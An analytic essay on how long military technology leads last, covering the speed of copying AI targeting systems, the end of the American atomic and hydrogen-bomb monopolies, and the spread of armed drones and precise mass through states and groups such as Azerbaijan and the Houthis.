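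Robert Grossman and Emily Goldman make the best argument that a lead in AI could be hard to copy as a whole. Grossman is a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman, whom Gilli and Gilli criticised, now works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). They define analytic superiority as the advantage a military gains by collecting data, building models and using them while preventing its enemy from doing the same. A project can fail at any step. The data may be poor, the model may never leave the laboratory, or the soldiers may lack the training to use it.

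One of their examples is Google, which in 2003 unveiled a new system for storing and analysing huge amounts of data. Competitors had nothing similar until an open-source version called Hadoop appeared, and by then Google had moved on to its next generation. A military example is the NSA's Real Time Regional Gateway, deployed in Iraq in 2007. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images and reports from raids, and cut the time for getting information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

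These examples suggest that a good process for producing AI tools can outlast any one of the tools. Grossman and Goldman offer a framework and some illustrations, but they do not measure how long such a lead lasts against an enemy. Google's competitors were not trying to corrupt its data, but a military rival would. The article also contains good evidence that leads can be short-lived, as in Ukraine's drone war. Grossman and Goldman say that a "good enough" model in use is worth more than a better one in the laboratory. A rival may therefore not need to match the leader's process if it can buy or build something adequate.

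### Copying an AI targeting system

Suppose a state uses AI to find targets for its artillery. Drones film the battlefield, a program marks enemy vehicles and works out their positions, and an officer approves the targets before the guns fire. A rival with an ordinary army and access to world markets wants the same system. The times below are invented to show how the layers fit together.

| Layer | Quickest route | Time | More like a file or a jet engine? |
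|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Steal them, or adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | 1 month | File |
| Training data | Film and label the leader's vehicles | 4 months | File, once someone has collected them |
| Chips | Buy them through intermediaries | 3 months | Jet engine to make, but often for sale |
| Sensors and weapons | Buy camera drones and use existing guns | 3 months | Between the two |
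| Integration and trained users | Connect the parts and train the crews | 12 months | Jet engine |

If the rival works on the first four layers at the same time and starts integration when all of them are ready, then

T(copy) = max[T(weights), T(data), T(chips), T(sensors)] + T(integration) = 4 + 12 = 16 months

Now suppose the leader guards its weights so well that the rival needs three months to adapt an open-weight model instead. The total is still 16 months, because the data take longer than three months. If export controls mean that chips take ten months, the total becomes 22. Without those controls, the rival could also settle for a basic version in a few units. If integration then takes only three months, it has something useful after seven.

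Stolen weights might help the rival counter the leader's system sooner than they help it build its own. The leader trained its model to recognise the rival's vehicles, so unless both armies use similar equipment, the rival can't immediately use the model to find the leader's. But the rival can show the model pictures of its own tanks under different nets and paint, and see which ones the model misses. It could have better camouflage within weeks, more than a year before its own targeting system was ready.

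## How the American atomic monopoly ended

The American atomic monopoly lasted about four years and six weeks, from 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It was probably the most powerful lead any state has had in a single weapon, so if any narrow lead could make a state dominant, this one should have.

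The bomb's design was easy to copy because a spy could carry it out of a laboratory on paper. Producing the plutonium was very hard, since the Soviet Union had to build its own mines, reactors and chemical plants.

### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Most American officials expected the atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects the forecasts of generals and scientists, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those of the CIA.

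| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime atomic research | September 1944 | Three or four years to catch up |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
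| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA (then the Central Intelligence Group) | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated on 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Bush and Conant's estimate came closest. The CIA repeated its own estimate five days before the Soviet test. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later argued that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That is roughly fair for the earliest date the CIA gave, but the date it considered most probable was nearly four years too late.

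People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves, for example, knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he thought little of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, since a shortage of uranium and a ruined economy did slow the Soviet project. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to make a poor country put the bomb before everything else. Uranium also proved fairly plentiful once people had a reason to look for it.

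CIA analysts made the same mistake about uranium, despite having evidence against it. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons of it a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for this.

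They also based their Soviet timetable on the American project, without accounting for whatever the Soviet Union could learn from it. Another problem, Gordin notes, is that many people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

### How the Soviet Union gained time

In October 1941, before any atomic bomb existed, a Soviet agent in London supplied a secret British report that one was feasible. The historian David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that nobody acted on it at first because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, but by early 1945 it employed only about 1,000 people. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an account of Holloway's research, describes Soviet leaders as well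 informed but in no hurry, even just before the first American test.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and nine days later. Like Austria with the needle gun, it had known about the weapon for years but did not take the threat seriously enough until it saw the weapon used.

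The Soviet programme was enormous for a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, of whom only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and nuclear plants. Most of the others mined uranium, searched for it or worked in construction.

Soviet scientists saved time by using information from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and warned that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which can make a badly designed bomb go off too soon. Soviet physicists had not discovered this because they had no plutonium to study. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, and Yulii Khariton, who led the bomb's design, chose to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to get a quick result.

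The Soviets also had help from public sources. Before the German invasion, Khariton and a colleague had used a published paper by the physicist Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb. Steury adds that the Soviets had the great advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

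The Soviet Union also took about 200 specialists from Germany. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure in making uranium metal for the reactors. A Soviet search party found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought the oxide saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet project are fairly consistent, at about one to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, as saying "maybe one or two years at most". The newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reports that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same range in 1950 for Fuchs alone. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the Western spies together. Flerov had a reason to play down the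 spies' contribution and Dean did not, so their agreement is some evidence for that range.

A CIA review of a book about Fuchs calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet spying. That claim is hard to reconcile with the project's delays. The Soviets had to shut down their first production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Although the Americans thought the Soviet Union had been remarkably quick, the test came twenty months after the Soviet government's target date, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

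If spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, then without it the first Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had predicted. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the monopoly by a quarter to a half.

### Few bombs and few bombers

In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, according to Nuclear Secrecy (2012). At the time, the US had enough material for one or two. The table gives the official stockpile figures from the Department of Energy (1993) and the higher figures Gartner gives in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

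| Year | Bombs, official figures | Total power, official figures (megatons) | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The two series differ by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, but in both, the stockpile did not reach the air force's minimum until 1949. On the official figures, the United States had 13 bombs or fewer for the first two and a half years of its monopoly. It may have been able to use even fewer at short notice. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

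Each bomb also needed a specially modified aircraft and a team of specialists to assemble it. By January 1949, Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for atomic bombing, had more than 120 suitable aircraft and six assembly teams, according to Weapons and Warfare. The crews were still poorly trained. When General Curtis LeMay, the new commander, ordered a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, that winter, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. In a briefing on the command's forces eight months after the monopoly ended, Montgomery (1950) counted 512 bombers, half of which could carry atomic bombs.

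### War plans that did not promise victory

American planners thought of the bomb as a more powerful version of the bombing they had done in the Second World War. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their plans in order. Pincher, from 1946, called for an immediate atomic air offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India, while the country mobilised for a possible invasion of the Soviet Union. For Broiler, in 1947, planners had to assume much smaller forces. For Crankshaft, in 1948, they considered attacking the Soviet population directly to break its will, but decided against it because they did not understand well enough how killing civilians would affect morale.

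In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon reported that it expected atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but not to defeat the country. It thought the attacks might even unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Harmon was an air force general, so army or navy rivalry with the air force is unlikely to explain the committee's doubts.

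American planners accepted the committee's conclusion in their next plan, Offtackle. As Holloway describes it, Soviet armies would advance into Western Europe, and the Western allies would be too weak to stop them. The allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union and eventually land on the continent again, much as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have expected a similar war. They strengthened their air defences, but their best counter to the bomb was their army, which could take the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

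A later study at Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, supports the American planners' doubts. According to Holloway, it found that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have been enough to win a war against the Soviet Union.

### Using the monopoly without a war

Stalin became more stubborn in negotiations after the bomb, although some American officials had hoped it would make him easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviet delegation took a hard line on the postwar settlement because Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. He called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness". It was the quickest Soviet response to the bomb, taking only a month and requiring no new technology.

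In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, named after the financier Bernard Baruch. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. American Scientist reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan an attempt to secure "a veiled monopoly for the United States".

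Molotov's objection had some merit, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. A more generous offer might also have failed. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

In June 1948 Soviet forces began the Berlin blockade by closing the roads and railways to the western half of the city. The next month Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, though none had the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after the Western allies had supplied the city by air for almost a year. The bomb did not deter him from starting the blockade, though it may have helped deter him from shooting down the transport aircraft.

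The monopoly did have some political value, though far too little to make the Soviet Union obey. Holloway believes it gave American leaders the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe, as they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. It also made Stalin more cautious about war.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* lists advocates of preventive war including Groves, LeMay, Szilard, Winston Churchill, John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell and Churchill favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb. Russell wanted to prevent a later war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and he would have been prepared to carry out the threat.

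In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this, though they left the decision to him. Truman never adopted the recommendation. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

Two of the best-known public appeals for preventive war came too late to matter, a year after the Soviet Union tested its bomb. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for a willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College for recommending preventive war in an interview.

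### Was the monopoly too short, or did Washington waste it?

Quester (2000), in *Nuclear Monopoly*, asks why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb to retaliate with. His answer, as Blackwell summarises it, is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. This implies that the monopoly lasted long enough for an attack and that Americans chose not to launch one.

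The stockpile was small partly because Washington did not hurry, so its size is weaker evidence than it appears that four years was too short. The United States built 123 bombs in 1949. If it had built them at that rate from the beginning of 1947, it would have had about 130 by the end of that year instead of 13, and about 255 a year later. It probably could not have gone that fast, because some of the later growth depended on more efficient designs first tested in 1948. Even so, T(scale) was partly a political choice. The forecasts made it easier to wait, since a president who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to rush.

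T(settle) was the harder problem. To make the monopoly permanent, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union, inspect it indefinitely or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt its laboratories. Quester himself thinks a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. Bismarck could settle quickly with Austria in 1866 because he asked for little, but the United States would have struggled to find a small demand that kept the bomb out of Soviet hands for good. Threatening war unless Stalin accepted inspection was perhaps the best chance. His behaviour in London and Berlin suggests that he would have resisted, although nobody gave him that ultimatum.

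Quester is therefore probably right about why the United States did not attack, and the war plans show why an attack would not have made it dominant. By 1949 the United States could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities without risking nuclear retaliation, but it could not have kept the Red Army out of Western Europe during the war or ruled the Soviet Union afterwards.

This is good evidence for the sceptics, but they should not treat American restraint as a general limit on narrow leads. A more ruthless government might have produced bombs faster and used them, but it would still have faced the Soviet army and a very large country.

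### The hydrogen bomb

The second American nuclear lead, in the hydrogen bomb, was shorter. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a much more powerful fusion reaction. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop one. Beria asked for draft decrees as soon as the newspapers reported this, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

| Date | Test | Power |
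|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American "Mike" device, the first with the two-stage design | 10 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet "layer cake", an intermediate type | About 0.4 megatons |
| Spring 1954 | American series in the Pacific | Up to 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | First Soviet two-stage bomb | 1.6 megatons |

According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, CIA historians wrote that the Soviet test of 1953 came "a scant nine months" after the American one. That figure understates the gap, because the Soviet device, known as the layer cake, had a different design and about a twenty-fifth of the power of the American device, Mike. The Soviet Union took three years to match Mike's two-stage design. But Mike was too big to use as a weapon, and the gap was less than two years if counted from the American tests of 1954.

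Spying seems to have made little difference this time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas from two years earlier, but the Americans had not yet found a design that worked. Andrei Sakharov, who invented the layer cake, belonged to a group that did not see the stolen material. Soviet scientists later collected radioactive debris from the American tests of 1954 and learned from it that the explosions were thermonuclear, but Holloway says they did not work out the design that way. Instead they could draw on the laboratories, plutonium plants and experienced physicists left from the programme to copy the first bomb, which made the next weapon easier to develop.

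Norris (2013) observes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each later American improvement, from smaller warheads to more accurate missiles, and that the United States never managed to exploit its superiority. For much of the 1950s, the Soviet stockpile may have been only about a tenth the size of the American one. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly as a substitute for large armies, but he did not think he could safely use the American lead. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, four months before the Soviet two-stage test, he told the Soviet leaders that a country that used such weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". The wind would carry the fallout around the Northern Hemisphere regardless of which side had more bombs.

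## How precision strike and armed drones spread

Large armed drones reached 48 states in less than 25 years, whereas only nine states have nuclear weapons about eighty years after the first test. Cheaper guided weapons have also reached armed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen.

Precision strike means hitting a chosen target from a distance with one or a few weapons instead of hundreds. In *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Horowitz says that in the Second World War a dozen bombers might each drop dozens of bombs to knock out one factory. American aircraft began using laser-guided bombs in large numbers over Vietnam in 1972. Other countries used guided missiles against ships. Egypt sank an Israeli destroyer with Soviet-made missiles in 1967, and Argentina sank a British one with a French-made missile in 1982. Vehicles and buildings far inland were harder to find and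 hit than ships, which stand out on radar against the sea, and for decades no other state could strike them on anything like the American scale.

GPS removed much of that difficulty for fixed targets. In 2000 the US government stopped deliberately degrading the signal for civilian users, after which a cheap receiver could guide an aircraft to within about ten metres of any point on a map.

### The first users of armed drones

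The best records cover MALE (medium altitude, long endurance) drones, such as the American Predator and Reaper and the Turkish TB2. These are reusable aircraft that can circle for many hours, film the ground and fire small missiles. The table shows when some states carried out their first known drone strikes. Most entries come from *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025), a list kept by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK.

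| Year | State | Drone | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | United States | Predator | Own industry |
| 2004 | Israel | Several types | Own industry |
| 2008 | Britain | Reaper | United States |
| 2015 | Pakistan | Burraq | Own production, reportedly of a Chinese design |
| 2015 | Iraq | CH-4 | China |
| 2016 | Iran | Iranian types, in Syria | Own industry |
| 2016 | Turkey | TB2 | Own industry |
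| 2019 | France | Reaper, in Mali | United States |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | TB2 | Turkey |
| 2021 | Ethiopia | Several types | China, Turkey and Iran |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso | TB2 | Turkey |
| 2023 | Mali | TB2 | Turkey |

Until 2015 only the United States, Israel and Britain had carried out known drone strikes, so the United States led all but two friendly states for about 14 years. The number of operators then grew quickly, and Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* estimates that it more than doubled after the beginning of 2021. The count of 48 operators dates from March 2025, when the group's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) added Italy, Romania, Rwanda, Albania, Kenya and the Maldives. That count excludes one-way drones and may miss some operators because of secrecy.

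### American restraint and the Turkish and Chinese sales

The United States was slow to export its own armed drones. It belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal 1987 agreement whose members agree to sell only rarely any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The founders were thinking of missiles, but the limit also covers the Reaper. China never joined. Turkey is a member, but its TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, which is below the limit.

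The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) tracks drone transfers from 1995 to September 2023. It records 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 onwards. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier by 2021, helped by quick delivery and publicity from wars in which its drones were used. The United States loosened its interpretation of the export rules in July 2020 but still rarely sold armed drones.

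CNAS argues that American restraint led to the Chinese and Turkish competition. Turkey's history supports this, since it developed armed drones after Washington refused to sell it any for its war against Kurdish militants. But price mattered too. An American Reaper costs about $30 million and a Turkish TB2 roughly $5 million, and many of Turkey's customers could not have afforded the Reaper anyway.

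China looks more important if one counts aircraft instead of sales. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts 587 Chinese drones in 20 African countries, compared with 325 Israeli, 291 Turkish and 247 American drones on the continent. Only 29 of the American drones date from after 2020. Governments have done little to control this trade. According to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones, and existing export rules cover only part of the problem.

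Most of the new operators bought their drones because building them is still difficult. Indonesia spent at least seven years developing an armed drone, cancelled the project in 2022 and agreed the next year to buy 12 from Turkey.

### Iran's drone industry

Iran built its own drones partly because it could buy few modern aircraft abroad after the 1979 revolution. In 1985, during its war with Iraq, it introduced the Mohajer-1, a small drone that photographed Iraqi positions. Its armed Shahed-129 was in service by about 2014 and the Mohajer-6 by 2019. The most influential Iranian design has been the Shahed-136, the one-way drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026), Horowitz and Kahn put its price at $20,000 to $50,000 and its range at up to 2,000 kilometres.

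The Shahed is cheap partly because it has few specialized military parts. Its engine copies a small German aircraft engine, and Shaheds recovered in Ukraine contained many ordinary electronic parts from Western companies. The basic version flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it needs no pilot, camera or satellite link. Smaller groups can buy civilian drones without going through an arms supplier. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, says that more than 65 non-state groups are known to have drones of some kind.

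Iran also armed its allies. The Lebanese group Hezbollah flew an Iranian-made drone over Israel in 2004 and hit an Israeli warship with an Iranian-supplied missile in 2006. CNAS lists the Houthis, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, Russia and Tajikistan among the other recipients of Iranian one-way drones. In 2026 Russia advertised a goal of making up to 1,000 of its own version of the Shahed a day, according to Horowitz and Kahn. That goal is very ambitious, at about six times the rate at which Russia launched them in October 2025. Some analysts think Iran has in turn adopted Russian improvements against jamming. The United States, a much stronger state, has also copied the Shahed with its LUCAS drone.

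### Azerbaijan's victory in 2020

Azerbaijan's war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh shows how much a middle power can gain from drones it has bought. Azerbaijan ordered TB2 drones in June 2020 and was using them by the autumn, so soon that Drone Wars UK suspects Turkish contractors flew them. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) lists the rest of its fleet as about 36 Israeli reconnaissance drones and 240 Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target.

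To find Armenian air defences, Azerbaijan converted old An-2 propeller aircraft to fly by remote control and sent them out as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the An-2s, they gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan attacked them with loitering munitions and radar-seeking missiles. Turkish equipment jammed many of the radars that still worked. In the first phase of the war, Azerbaijani drones destroyed around sixty air-defence systems. Armenian forces shot down only two TB2s.

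Better Russian jammers and air-defence missiles later made the drones less effective, but the war was short, and these defences were too few and arrived too late.

Calcara and colleagues argue that the drones helped the side that was already stronger. In 2000 Armenia spent $152 million on defence and Azerbaijan spent $141 million. By 2020 Armenia was spending $638 million and Azerbaijan, with its gas revenue, $2.2 billion. Azerbaijan also had Turkish jamming units, experienced operators and advice, and some sources say that Turkish commanders ran the drone campaign.

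The most important battle took place in fog, which kept Azerbaijan from using its drones. About 400 of its special forces marched for five days through forests and over cliffs to reach the city of Shusha, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops for it street by street. Armenia gave in once the city fell. Azerbaijan still needed good infantry to take Shusha, but over six weeks its drones had destroyed vehicles, guns and supplies that might have helped Armenia hold the city.

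The result has also lasted. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day. Its lead in drones may have been temporary, but it lasted long enough for Azerbaijan to take the limited territory it wanted.

### The Houthis in the Red Sea

The Houthis control Yemen's capital and most of its north-west. In late 2023 they began attacking ships in and around the southern Red Sea, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. They used one-way drones, explosive boats, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles, a type of weapon that nobody had fired in combat before. The Wilson Center's *Timeline* records two ballistic missiles fired at the American destroyer Mason on 26 November and more at three merchant ships on 3 December.

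By the end of 2024 the Houthis had targeted more than 100 merchant ships, sunk two and killed four sailors, according to NewsNation's *What to know as Yemen’s Houthi rebels launch new, more violent attacks*. Most shipping companies stayed away even though so few ships were sunk. Traffic through the Red Sea fell from about 25,000 merchant ships a year before the attacks to around 10,000 by March 2025, according to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025). The White House published these numbers while justifying an air campaign, but later data also show a large and lasting fall. Estado de Minas' *Crise no Mar Vermelho* (2026) reports IMF figures showing that traffic through the Suez Canal was just over half its earlier level in August 2026.

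The American air campaign began on 15 March 2025 and ended in May with a truce that Oman arranged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Yemen* (2026), the Houthis agreed to stop targeting American vessels and the United States agreed to stop its strikes. The truce did not cover other countries' ships, and in July 2025 the Houthis used drones, missiles and armed boats to sink the Greek-owned cargo ship Eternity C.

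A year later they announced an embargo on Saudi shipping. They claimed attacks on at least nine ships between 20 July and 24 August 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) lists four of these attacks as confirmed by Saudi or Yemeni authorities, a shipping company or a ship's master. The deadliest was on the cargo ship Tihamah. Yemen's government said that three ballistic missiles hit it, and at least four crew members and two rescuers died.

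Traffic remained low even when the Houthis were not firing. Gulf News' *Bab al-Mandab ship traffic shows signs of recovery* (2026) reports that an average of about 34 ships a day passed through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea in early November, when there were no confirmed attacks on merchant ships. That is roughly half the old level of about 68 a day, based on the White House's figure of 25,000 a year.

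The Houthis had outside help developing these capabilities. American officials say Iran gave them weapons, targeting information and military advice. The targets were also unusually easy. A merchant ship is large and slow, has no air defences, and normally broadcasts its position so other ships can avoid it.

### Precise mass

Horowitz calls the use of accurate, cheap weapons in very large numbers "precise mass". He attributes it to commercial manufacturing, advances in AI and autonomy, and guidance technology that is now about fifty years old. Precision used to let a rich military destroy a target with fewer weapons. Now poorer states, and sometimes armed groups, can have accurate weapons in large numbers.

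A rough calculation shows where the advantage lies. Suppose a Shahed costs $35,000 and the defenders shoot down 80 percent, the upper end of what Horowitz and Kahn say is often possible. Each drone that arrives then costs

$35,000 ÷ 0.2 = $175,000

An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million and carries roughly 450 kilograms of explosive, while a Shahed carries perhaps 50. Nine Shaheds must get through to deliver as much explosive as one Tomahawk, and getting nine through costs about $1.6 million. If every Tomahawk got through, the two weapons would cost nearly the same per kilogram delivered.

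The Shahed is much better value against a radar, a fuel tank or an electricity transformer, which a 50-kilogram warhead can wreck, than against a bridge or a bunker, where it saves little money. It can also force defenders to use expensive missiles, as when the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones. A country that could never build a Tomahawk can make Shaheds by the thousand. According to a 2026 Hoover Institution analysis, low cost is not enough, because an army must also be able to replace and adapt its weapons quickly.

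Advanced AI has contributed little to the spread of precision strike and armed drones so far. Horowitz says precise mass does not depend on large language models, and a Shahed flying to a fixed point needs hardly any AI.

### The case against a drone revolution

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli called concerns that drones would spread military power "significantly exaggerated", arguing that the aircraft is only part of what a drone force needs. Their *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016) points to the cost and complexity of the supporting network and the experience needed to run it. A Predator needed satellite links, ground stations, mechanics and people to study the video. The US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one in the air around the clock. Their article in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016),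 adds that even if a state had all this, an enemy could defeat its drones with rifles or off-the-shelf software.

Calcara and colleagues, including both Gillis, later used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test three popular claims: that drones favour the attacker, help the weaker side, and make close combat unnecessary. They found evidence against all three. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones survive only if skilled troops and other weapons support them.

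In the battle for Idlib in Syria in early 2020, Turkey did great damage with about twenty armed drones, but it also relied on hacking Syrian soldiers' phones to locate them and on jamming Syrian radars. When the Syrians stopped using phones and began sending orders on paper, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage. Syrian forces also brought in Russian short-range air defences and shot down ten drones within a few days.

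Later evidence supports the doubters on large drones. In 2026 Small Wars Journal counted more than 70 Predators and Reapers lost to the Houthis and Iran since 2016, at least 45 of them in operations against Iran that year. Together they were worth more than $1 billion. Neither enemy had strong air defences, and the American drones had the best support in the world. Complex drones also remain hard to match. CNAS (2024) found that Ukraine could not fully close the gap with Russia in military-grade drones, because these depend on specialised military technology.

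The doubters were wrong to expect drones to do little to redistribute military power. Their reasoning fits a Reaper, whose crew has to find a moving person, watch him for hours and bring the aircraft home. A Shahed crew needs a launcher and a set of coordinates, so it depends much less on the organisation and infrastructure that Gilli and Gilli thought weaker states would struggle to provide. A Shahed attack can also be worthwhile even if air defences shoot down most of the drones. Calcara and colleagues said they were studying large drones, so the Shahed does not refute their findings about Syria or Nagorno-Karabakh, but it does weaken their advice to be cautious about radical changes to armed forces.

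Ethiopia complicates Calcara and colleagues' claim about weaker sides. They note that the Syrian factions did not turn to drones when they were close to collapse, but Ethiopia's government did in 2021, when rebels from the Tigray region were advancing towards the capital. It reportedly used Chinese, Turkish and Iranian drones, and by the end of December the rebels had retreated to Tigray. Drones probably contributed a good deal to the retreat. Still, the side that gained was a recognised government with money and foreign suppliers, much as Calcara and colleagues would expect.

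### What late adopters gained

Some states gained almost nothing from armed drones. Iraq received between four and eight Chinese CH-4s in 2015, but crashes and maintenance problems had left only one working by 2019, according to an American military report. One Iraqi drone strike mistakenly killed nine friendly militia fighters. Jordan bought six CH-4s in 2016, was dissatisfied with them and put them up for sale. When six TB2s arrived in Niger in May 2022, the country was still training its pilots and image analysts and had not finished the base. The Drone Wars UK count includes all three countries, so it is a much better measure of possession than of military power.

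Armed drones let other late adopters attack militants from the air without buying an expensive air force. Burkina Faso used its TB2s in November 2023 against fighters trying to take the town of Djibo. But the drones have not ended the insurgencies in the region. In late 2025, nearly three years after Mali announced that it had TB2s, jihadists were still strong enough to cut much of the fuel supply to its capital. An army with accurate weapons can also still choose the wrong target. In December 2023 a Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival.

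The Houthis gained the power to disrupt trade but not to control the sea. Many ships went around Africa, which took longer and cost their owners more, but the goods kept moving. The Houthis sank no American warship, and they left American vessels alone during the truce.

A state can also lose its advantage over a neighbour as soon as the neighbour buys similar weapons. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had Chinese armed drones by mid-2023. Less than two years later, its rival Rwanda was also listed as an operator of armed drones.

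## How military AI spreads through commercial, open and stolen software

Most states got their armed drones by buying them. Rivals can get AI software in more ways, partly because anyone with a copy of a program can make another for almost nothing. A military can buy the software, download it, train another model to imitate it, steal it or hire people who know how to build it. If it can't legally buy the chips it needs, it may be able to rent or smuggle them.

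### Buying commercial products

The simplest way to get AI is to buy a product already on general sale. Nvidia's Jetson modules, for example, are small computers for robots and cameras, powerful enough to recognise a vehicle in a drone's video. Steckler reports that Russian and Ukrainian drones contain them, and that Russia gets them through grey markets. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence found one in Russia's V2U drone.

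The module does not come with combat footage, a model trained on the enemy's vehicles or a crew that knows how to use it. Even the US military has trouble supplying these. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, which provides AI to Army programmes, said that the Army's data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". The Navy was keeping only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

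### Open-weight models in Chinese military projects

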